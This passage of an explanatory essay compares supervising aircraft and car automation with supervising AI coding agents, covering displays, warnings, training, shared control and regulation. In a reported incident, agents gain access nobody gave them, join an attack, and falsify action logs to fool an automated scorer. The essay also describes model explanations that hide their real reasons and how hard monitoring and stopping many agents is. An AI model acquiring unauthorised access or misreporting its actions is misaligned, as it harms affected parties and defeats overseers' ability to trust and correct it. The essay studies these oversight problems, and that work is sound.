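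Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This looks more like a better agent than like careless staff. (Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in that reading.)

These figures don't measure whether people interrupt at the right moments. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, gives a 93 per cent approval rate for agents' requests for permission. If two requests in every 100 were dangerous, a user who approved 93 might have refused both dangerous ones, or might have refused seven harmless ones and approved both dangerous ones. To measure supervision, a researcher would have to know which requests were dangerous, as Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh knew which malfunctions their automation had missed.

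Another difference is that AI agents can acquire access that nobody gave them, as the OpenAI agents did in the Hugging Face incident. Their official limits therefore didn't reliably show what they could do. MCAS used authority that Boeing had given it, and although an autopilot may use its authority at the wrong time, it doesn't try to gain more.

### Can you ask an agent what it is doing?

AI agents are much less silent than the flight computers of the 1990s. A user can ask an agent the first question on the pilots' list, "What is it doing now?", and get an answer in seconds. Agents also produce a running record of their actions and often of their reasoning.

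But people have to read what agents write. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the Hugging Face incident. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. A person who spent ten seconds on each item would need more than 194 hours, or about 24 working days, to read them all, so the attack would probably have been over before she reached the first messages about Hugging Face.

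Hugging Face had a similar problem and used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents did in hours what the company says would usually take days. This makes the data more usable, but the people in charge then depend on a second automated system for information about the first.

The record can also be wrong because the agent falsified it, whereas a pilot's faulty altimeter is not the result of tampering by the autopilot. Agents successfully falsified some of their recorded actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. The falsification was small in scale, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than a person.

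The agents did not seem inclined to change the record of their reasoning, and they often stated their intentions openly in it. This helps explain why OpenAI expects monitoring of that reasoning to work. But an agent's stated reasons may not always be the real ones. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. The experiment shows that explanations can be misleading, but those models are now old, so it doesn't show how often today's agents give misleading ones.

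Norman wanted an autopilot that would speak up like a first officer, and AI agents come much closer to this. According to CFA UK, Claude Code stops to ask its user a question on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as the user interrupts it. These questions help when the agent notices that something is unclear, but not when it is confidently wrong, which is when a supervisor most needs to hear from it.

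### Redirecting many agents at once

An agent should be easier to redirect than a flight computer because a programmer can tell it to leave the payment code alone and carry on with everything else. Woods and Sarter wanted this kind of partial direction, which all-or-nothing automation did not allow. But this argument is mostly about what the controls make possible, and the figures on interruptions don't measure how reliably people correct an agent halfway through a mistake.

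Plain language also has limits as a way to control an agent. A user who tells an agent to delete the old files may mean last year's drafts, but the agent may also delete a backup that nobody has opened for months. Norbert Wiener's factory owner had the same trouble with his instructions. Some systems also don't let the user correct them. When Hugging Face's staff sent records of the attack to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish people investigating an attack from people carrying one out. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own machines.

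Stopping agents can be harder than stopping an autopilot because there may be hundreds of them. OpenAI began to stop the tests on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. On 23 July it reported that everything using the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. The company is now building tools to halt tests across the whole organisation, which suggests that its staff had no quick way to do this.

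### When is it safe to pause?

Most programming tasks can wait overnight, whereas an aircraft can't stop in mid-air while the crew think. This is the best reason to doubt that AI agents will fail in the same way as cockpit automation. If an agent does nothing until a person approves its next action, she can take as long as she likes to decide, and even a slow, distracted supervisor can prevent harm.

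The advantage depends on somebody using the pause. With automatic approval, the agent keeps going while the supervisor reads. If it takes one action every five seconds and she checks its work every five minutes, it takes 60 actions between checks. If it goes wrong at a random moment, it takes about 30 more actions on average before she sees the first mistake. She can undo all of them if the agent is editing a draft, but not if it is sending emails to customers.

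Many sessions don't give her this problem, because half of Claude Code's turns, the stretches of work it does between messages from the user, last 45 seconds or less. But the longest turns have become longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, according to jc-aiwiki. A company that runs thousands of turns a day can expect a few that long every day.

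A pause may also leave a job half done. An agent moving 10,000 customer accounts to a new system might have moved 6,000 when its supervisor stops it. If the old system is still running, she has plenty of time to investigate. If it isn't, 4,000 customers have no working account, and she has to finish or reverse the move quickly. A supervisor therefore needs to know whether a particular task has a safe stopping point, which can change during the task.

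### When work outgrows the reviewers

Even if each piece of work can wait, reviewers may not have enough hours in the month to check it all. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

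Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

We can convert these percentages into approximate numbers of pull requests, taking the early-2025 volume as 100:

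| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

Written reviews grew by about two-thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did. This agrees with the finding by He and colleagues that the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month. Reviewers seem to have each done about as much careful checking as before, while most of the extra work went through with a silent approval or with no human review. Automated review made up for much of the missing human review, rising from about 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests.

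He and colleagues conclude that code quality did not drop suddenly, which is as much as their data can show. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the problems, or perhaps human reviewers had not been catching many. But reversals are a crude measure, and they miss code that works today but will be hard to maintain in two years.

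The company was also unusual, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents in popular public software projects and found no recorded review for 61 per cent of them. Agents wrote 72 per cent of the review comments on the rest. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so humans probably checked more of it than the records show.

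When people do review agents' code, the review seems to take more effort. He and colleagues found that pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to completion, after adjusting for size. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, so the extra effort may take different forms in different organisations.

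This shortage of attention is more like the queue of requests from Waymo's cars than a pilot's last 50 seconds before hitting a mountain. A reviewer with 30 pull requests waiting has no such deadline, but her colleagues want their work approved, and she can approve a request without comment in a few seconds.

### Skill, and a missing experiment

The evidence is thinnest on operators' skill. AWS does not discuss whether automation had weakened its engineers' abilities. They lacked a procedure for restarting the server manager because none had ever been established, not because they had forgotten it. The colonoscopy study and the trial of programmers learning a new library suggest that people who rely on AI can lose skills or fail to acquire them. Neither tested people who had spent months supervising agents and then had to take over from one, so the claim that such people will lose their skills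 as pilots do rests, for now, on analogy.

Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on how quickly drivers take over from automation, but research on AI agents has no clear counterpart. The evidence on supervising agents comes mostly from usage records and incident reports, which show what people did but not what they would have done with more time or a better display.

An experiment could fill the gap fairly cheaply. Researchers could ask programmers to supervise an agent on a realistic job while doing other work, and have the agent begin a series of steps that would end in deleting data. Some programmers would have 30 seconds to stop it and others ten minutes. Half of each group would review and approve each action, while the other half would let actions be approved automatically and interrupt when they saw fit. If nearly everyone with ten minutes stopped the agent, lack of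 time would be the main problem. If many of them still missed the mistake, longer warnings would do little good by themselves.

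## Which changes to design, training and rules help?

Better displays and warnings can help a supervisor notice a problem when the automation is silent, and better controls can help them change what the system is doing. Training can prepare people for situations they haven't met before. Engineers can also let the machine handle the fastest emergencies by itself. All of these remedies require money or attention, and in some experiments they made people perform worse.

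### Displays that show what happens next

Woods and Sarter doubted that minor changes to the autopilot's mode labels would help much, and thought that telling pilots to watch the labels more closely generally didn't work. They wanted new displays that would highlight changes of mode as well as the current mode, and show what the automation should do next and when. The displays should also let pilots spot anything abnormal at a glance, without reading several items and working out what they mean together.

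The pilot whose aircraft is about to climb through its selected altitude of 10,000 feet can read the active mode from a label, but she has to remember that this mode won't stop the climb there. A side view would show the predicted flight path crossing the 10,000-foot line and continuing upwards, so she could see the problem even if she had forgotten the rule.

Woods and Sarter suggested a vertical display of this kind but expected it to be much harder to design than the moving map. Their criteria are goals for designers, and Woods and Sarter report no test of a display that meets them.

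Manufacturers could also make the automation easier to follow by removing modes. But airlines use different modes, and a mode that one airline leaves out of its training may be basic at another. Woods and Sarter therefore thought that simplification would need agreement across a competitive international industry.

### Warnings in stages

An autopilot quietly correcting for ice should alert the crew before it reaches its limit, but designers must decide how early. Woods and Sarter argued that designers often set simple alarms to go off too late or too early, and recommended feedback that builds up gradually.

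In the earlier example, an autopilot could counter 20 units of pull, and the pull grew by one unit every five seconds. Suppose that turbulence on ordinary flights often pushes the correction up to 12 units for a moment. An alarm set at 10 units would give the pilot 50 seconds' notice, but it would also go off on many flights where nothing was wrong. An alarm set at 18 units would avoid that problem but leave her only ten seconds. A staged warning could combine the two:

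| Correction | Warning | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | A bar beside the attitude display starts to fill | 50 s |
| 14 units | The bar changes colour and shows the direction of the pull | 30 s |
| 18 units | A tone sounds | 10 s |

The bar would flicker in turbulence, but this would take little of the pilot's attention. A loud alarm at 10 units would be much more disruptive. If real trouble occurs on one flight in 10,000 and turbulence sets off the alarm on one in 100, pilots will hear about 100 false alarms for every real one, and will probably learn to ignore it.

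Woods and Sarter also warned against giving too much feedback. A tone that sounded whenever the automation moved the trim would also sound during normal trimming, and could distract a crew in an emergency. They objected to adding a separate alarm after each accident, because a crew would have to make sense of all the alarms together. Their advice draws on experience and earlier research, but they did not run an experiment comparing staged warnings with single ones.

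### A buzz on the wrist

Pilots already watch many displays, so a new visual signal has to compete for their attention. Sklar and Sarter (1999), in *Good vibrations*, tested whether pilots would notice unexpected mode changes more reliably if they could feel a signal. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) reports that, of the 21 flight instructors in the simulator study, a third received only visual signals, a third only vibrations from a device worn like a watch, and a third both.

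Instructors who had only visual signals noticed 83 per cent of the changes, while those in the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. For one event, the vibration cut the response time from about five seconds to two, and for most other events it saved about one second. The vibration did not interfere with the visual tasks the instructors were doing at the same time.

Noticing more mode changes matters more than responding faster. Responding one second sooner makes little difference when 50 seconds are available, but a pilot who misses a mode change may not discover it until the aircraft does something unexpected. In the altitude example, that delay took 39 of the 50 seconds.

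Some instructors missed the warning vibrations while moving the controls with the same arm, and other vibrations in a real cockpit might hide them. A pilot who feels the buzz knows that something has changed but still has to work out what it means. The warning would therefore help more when pilots don't look at the mode label than when they look but misunderstand it. The experiment had only seven instructors in each group, too few to estimate the benefit precisely.

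### Advice that is sometimes wrong

A display can also tell the pilot what to do, which saves time if the advice is right. Giving the right advice is difficult when ice causes a stall, because the pilot should lower the nose if the wing has stalled but raise it if the tailplane has. Advice that confuses the two can be worse than no advice.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) tested two icing displays with pilots who each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had a status display, which showed where the ice was, nine had a command display, which recommended a response, and nine had neither. Accurate displays improved the pilots' performance, but inaccurate ones made it worse, especially when they gave commands or the icing was unfamiliar.

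Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, report the stall rates from this research. Pilots stalled in 30 per cent of cases without a display, about 18 per cent with accurate information and about 89 per cent with inaccurate information. The information was accurate 70 per cent of the time. At that reliability, the average stall rate with a display would be roughly

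$$0.70 \times 18\% + 0.30 \times 89\% \approx 39\%.$$

On these figures, the displays would cause more stalls than they prevented. They would have to be correct about 83 per cent of the time to prevent as many as they caused. The estimate is rough because the stall rates don't separate the two kinds of display and may cover different mixes of icing conditions.

Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be better than commands in high-risk work unless the advice is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, make an exception for urgent problems such as a stall, when a command may be better even if it risks some wrong actions. These recommendations are compatible if the choice depends on how much time the pilot has. A pilot with two minutes can use a status display to choose her own response, which she may not have time to do in three seconds.

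Bragg and colleagues also designed a display that would continuously show the icing system's current reliability. It could help pilots decide when to follow the system's advice, but they would also have to read the number and judge what it meant for them.

### How much should the automation explain?

Researchers call automation transparent if it gives people insight into its status, reasoning and expected results. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) reviewed 17 experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. They found that people who supervised transparent automation or responded to its proposals tended to perform better and understand the situation better, without a higher mental workload. The results varied with the task and with how well designers had built the extra information into the main display.

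*Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency* (Bond, Glenister and colleagues, 2021) shows how transparency can fail. In its experiment, 45 people directed drones in a fishing game that imitated the work of a US Navy patrol crew. When a drone couldn't drop its line, the least transparent version reported only an error, the middle version reported a deployment error, and the most transparent version reported that the drone had run out of the right bait.

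More transparency did not improve the participants' fishing or their awareness of the situation, and they became overwhelmed as it increased. Although the fullest message saved them from working out the cause, they were already following reports from several drones, and every detail gave them more to take in. The result may depend on the game's design and doesn't outweigh the review, which covers many more people and tasks.

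Bond and colleagues also cite work by Helldin (2014), who found that transparency improved performance and trust but could slow decisions and increase workload. A designer should therefore ask how much time the operator has. Suppose an explanation raises the share of correct decisions from 80 to 90 per cent but takes six seconds to read. It is probably worth having if the operator has a minute to decide, but an operator with five seconds will run out of time before she finishes reading.

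### Controls for part of the job

An operator who understands the problem may still have no way to correct it except by taking over completely. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) asked a broader question about what a machine would have to do to work with people as a good colleague does. Here are their challenges, with invented examples of how a flight-planning program might meet them.

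| Challenge | What the program might do |
|---|---|
| Commit to the joint task, and give notice before dropping out | Warn that it will soon lack the data to continue |
| Model what its partners are trying to do | Detect that the pilot is avoiding a storm rather than saving fuel |
| Be predictable | Respond to the same instruction in the same way each time |
| Be directable | Accept an instruction to stay north of the storm |
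| Make its status and intentions obvious | Show the next turn before the aircraft starts it |
| Interpret its partners' signals | Update the plan when the pilot starts an early descent |
| Negotiate goals | Offer a wider margin around the storm in return for a later arrival |
| Plan collaboratively | Let the pilot change one part of the route and keep the rest |
| Help manage attention | Hold minor messages until after the approach |
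| Keep the cost of coordination low | Make trivial changes without asking for confirmation |

The challenges can conflict. A program that explains every action it plans is easier to understand but takes more of the pilot's time. One that adapts to what the pilot seems to want may be less predictable. Klein and colleagues propose a research agenda and don't measure how much meeting each challenge would help.

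Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turned similar ideas into a working method in *Coactive Design*. Designers break a job into small parts and ask who can do each part, who could help, and what people and machines would need from each other. For each part, they consider whether the partners can observe what one another are doing, predict what they will do next and direct one another.

The method would change the design in the earlier hospital example, in which a controller adjusted two drug pumps using a faulty pressure sensor. A conventional designer might give the dosing to the controller and leave the nurse to switch it off if it fails. A designer using the new method would notice that the nurse can help with dosing, because she can check the patient's pressure by hand. To do so, she would need to see which pump was acting and what dose was coming next, and she would need a control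 that capped the dose without stopping the pump.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues tested the approach in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a US government competition in which 26 teams controlled simulated disaster-response robots. Their team came first. That is encouraging, but the teams also differed in software, skill and preparation, so we can't tell from the result how much the design method contributed.

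Making automation easy to direct takes more than dividing up the tasks between people and machines. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, point out that automating one part of a job creates new ways in which people and machines depend on each other. Designers also have to avoid directing automation so closely that its benefits are lost. NASA didn't fully trust its early Mars rovers to act by themselves, so a large team of engineers managed them in detail and left some of their abilities unused.

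Sometimes a simpler control is enough. Schutte, Goodrich and Williams evaluated a NASA system that lets a pilot direct the automation using only the stick and throttle (*Towards an Improved Pilot-Vehicle Interface for Highly Automated Aircraft*). The pilot can change the automation's course by pushing the stick instead of retyping a route while the aircraft keeps moving.

### Sharing control of a damaged aircraft

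*Resilient Flight Control* (Farjadian, David Woods and colleagues, 2021) presents a design that lets a pilot correct an autopilot without disconnecting it. The pilot detects that something is wrong, estimates how bad it is and decides how closely the aircraft should follow commands. The autopilot makes the fast control movements.

The pilot's main source of information is the capacity for manoeuvre, which is how much room the automation has left to move the controls. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, define it at any moment as

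$$c = 1 - \frac{|u|}{u_{\max}},$$

where $u$ is the current movement of a control and $u_{\max}$ is its limit. A control surface that can move 20 degrees and has already moved 15 has a quarter of its capacity left.

If damage leaves the surface only 60 per cent as effective as usual, the autopilot moves it further to compensate. The flight path may still look normal, but the displayed capacity falls. The captain of China Airlines flight 006 had to infer this kind of problem from the position of the control wheel.

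The pilot now gives the autopilot two numbers. One is her estimate of the surface's remaining effectiveness, in this case 0.6, which helps the autopilot adjust to the damage. The other, written $\mu$, tells it how hard to protect its remaining capacity. The designers set aside a buffer near the limit, and when the autopilot wants to enter it, the command becomes

$$u = \frac{u_{\text{wanted}} + \mu u_{\text{buffer}}}{1 + \mu},$$

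where $u_{\text{buffer}}$ is the point at which the buffer starts. (This is the version for a positive command.) If the buffer starts at 15 degrees and the autopilot wants 19, the pilot's choice has these effects:

| $\mu$ | Movement of the surface | Capacity left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 degrees | 5% |
| 1 | 17 degrees | 15% |
| 3 | 16 degrees | 20% |

With a higher $\mu$, the aircraft turns less sharply than the autopilot's original command called for but keeps more in reserve for a gust. Eraslan and colleagues call this graceful command degradation. A pilot might accept a wide turn in open sky to keep that reserve, but would want the sharpest turn available when heading for a mountain. The autopilot can calculate the commands, but it may not have the information to tell these situations apart.

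Eraslan and colleagues tested this arrangement in a simulator with an airline pilot and several university students. They also tested a version in which the pilot watched the capacity display and took over before the autopilot ran out of capacity. Both arrangements reduced errors in following the intended path and left more capacity overall.

Eraslan and colleagues describe their results as a first step. The experiments show that people can use the display after training, but not how an ordinary crew would manage during a real emergency. A pilot surrounded by alarms might struggle to estimate that a surface is 60 per cent effective, and a bad estimate could cause the autopilot to respond wrongly. The system also deals with damaged controls rather than false sensor readings. On the 737 MAX, a capacity display might have shown that the automation was moving the stabiliser a long way, but it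 would not have shown that the automation was acting on a false sensor reading.

### Training for surprises

Pilots can practise an emergency until they respond quickly, but the practice may lead them to respond wrongly to a different emergency that looks similar. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study for NASA in which 40 newly hired airline pilots faced a simulated version of the 1994 ATR-72 icing accident near Chicago. Fewer than half recovered. The pilots seemed to follow their training for stalls and steep banks, but did not make the corrections the icing required.

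In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) had twenty pilots practise dealing with control problems in a simulated aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Ten practised the failures in a predictable way, and ten practised the same failures with variation and no predictable pattern. The second group took longer to identify failures during practice but understood and handled a later surprise better. The groups did not differ significantly in two control tests, so the unpredictable training did not simply make pilots better at flying the aircraft.

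This is some of the best direct evidence that training can help, because the researchers compared two ways of practising the same failures. But they tested only ten pilots in each group, soon after the practice. We don't know how much of the advantage would remain a year later, when a pilot might need it.

Airlines often teach simpler routines because training time is short. Woods and Sarter found that some taught only the basic modes and left pilots to learn the others on the job. Others taught fixed "recipes", which are quick to learn but limited. When airlines improved their training, financial pressure encouraged them to shorten it rather than raise the standard pilots reached.

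Extra simulator training is expensive. Suppose an airline with 5,000 pilots adds a four-hour simulator session for each of them every year. Pilots train in pairs, so the airline needs 10,000 extra simulator hours a year. A simulator that runs 20 hours a day provides 7,300 hours a year, so the airline would need more than one additional machine, as well as instructors and pilots to cover the flights missed during training.

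In *Solving the brittleness problem*, Mohrmann (2026) argues that airlines should change both what they expect of pilots and how they train them. Pilots would still follow procedures in situations they recognise, but would also learn to question their assumptions and think of several explanations when no procedure fits. Mohrmann argues from accidents and does not report a trial of the proposal. Crews would also have to judge when to stop following a procedure, and improvising by mistake could be as dangerous as wrongly complying.

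Hand-flying practice is a more familiar remedy. Since 2013, the FAA has encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand when the workload is low. Its circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives more detailed advice on manual flying and on monitoring the automation, but airlines don't have to follow it. At a conference that the Flight Safety Foundation covered, an audience member complained that the industry expects pilots to rescue malfunctioning aircraft by hand, yet normally requires them to use automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing.

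More hand-flying should make pilots more precise, but it wouldn't give them much practice at diagnosing faults, which they were worse at in the experiment by Casner and colleagues. They would need to practise that in a simulator, with instruments that fail in ways they don't expect. Hand-flying also takes attention away from radio calls and other traffic, so the FAA recommends it when crews are less busy.

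### Taking the person out of the fastest loop

In some emergencies, no display or training will give people enough time. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 21 metres before it starts braking if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, but about three metres if an automatic system responds in 0.2 seconds. In such cases, it makes sense to let the machine detect the danger and act by itself.

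The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have had automatic ground-collision avoidance since 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't acted, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control. It can save a pilot who has blacked out in a hard turn and can't respond to a warning. It waits until very late to act, so it seldom interferes with deliberate low flying, and the pilot can override it.

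There is good evidence that automatic braking in cars helps. In *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, Jessica Cicchino (2017) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared the crash rates of US cars with and without these systems. Cars that only warned the driver had 27 per cent fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead than similar cars without the warning. Cars that could also brake automatically had 50 per cent fewer. More careful drivers may have chosen these features, but that doesn't easily explain the difference between the two systems.

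Automatic action works best when sensors can detect the danger reliably, the same response is nearly always right, and an unnecessary response does little harm. It should also end quickly and leave the person in a situation she can manage. MCAS met few of these conditions, and its failure shows that automating a fast decision can make it harder for the person to recover when the automation goes wrong.

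*Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness* describes a prototype that extends automatic protection to airline flying. The pilot flies while the automation monitors for a loss of control and intervenes if necessary, which reverses the usual arrangement on modern airliners. The pilot would get regular practice and know what the aircraft was doing, but would lose some of the relief an autopilot provides on a long flight.

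Even with good automatic protection, people have slower tasks to do. They have to maintain the system's sensors, know when it is switched off and deal with the situation after it acts. For example, after a car brakes itself to a stop on a motorway to avoid a collision, the driver may need to prevent another from behind. Somebody also has to record unnecessary activations, because braking for a shadow can cause an accident.

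### Do the rules require enough time?

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane without continuous supervision. When such a car needs the driver to take over, it makes a transition demand. It normally has to wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself, but it can begin at once if there is a severe fault. For a predictable event, such as the end of the motorway, the car has to make the demand early enough to stop beforehand if the driver doesn't respond. It also has to brake or swerve by itself to avoid an imminent collision.

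Ten seconds is several times the average takeover time in the driving experiments, but much less than the 35 to 40 seconds that drivers took to regain steady control in one experiment. At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation now allows, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. The regulation makes this less dangerous by requiring the car to be able to stop without the driver. Its tests check whether the car makes the takeover request and responds correctly, but don't require the manufacturer to show that a representative group of drivers can take over safely within ten seconds.

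After the MAX accidents, the US Congress changed aircraft certification through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The Act also directed the FAA to require safety assessments of significant design changes, and these must consider realistic pilot response times. This addresses Boeing's assumption that crews would deal with an MCAS malfunction within three seconds. However, the Act sets no standard number of seconds and no minimum share of crews who must succeed, so its effect depends on what evidence the FAA accepts as realistic.

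The Act also required new airliner designs to have an alerting system that helps crews decide which problem to deal with first. In 2022, Congress exempted two more versions of the MAX from this requirement, but required Boeing to improve the angle-of-attack information and give pilots a way to turn off false stall and overspeed warnings. Turning off a false warning would have spared the crews in both accidents at least one distraction.

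Article 14 of the EU AI Act is broader and less specific about time. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the system, those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and bring it to a safe state with a stop button or similar control. They should also be aware that they may rely on it too much. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

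The requirement for a safe state is useful because it makes developers consider what happens after somebody presses the stop button. But Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly a person must be able to notice a problem or stop the system, and it doesn't require an experiment to measure how quickly people do either. A company could provide a working stop button and good instructions without knowing how many supervisors would press the button in time.

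Making somebody legally responsible doesn't solve this problem either, because it gives them a strong reason to intervene but no more time to do so. US aviation rules hold the pilot in command responsible for a flight, however much of it is automated. In the Aerospace America article *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett argues that a pilot can delegate authority to automation but not responsibility for a safe outcome.

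A regulator could require a direct test, in which ordinary users do their usual work and have to deal with an unexpected fault. Demanding a high success rate would be expensive because it would take many people to show it. If 30 people all succeed, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one person in 100 would fail, the regulator would need about 300 people to take the test without a failure. For one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000. The result would cover only the fault tested.
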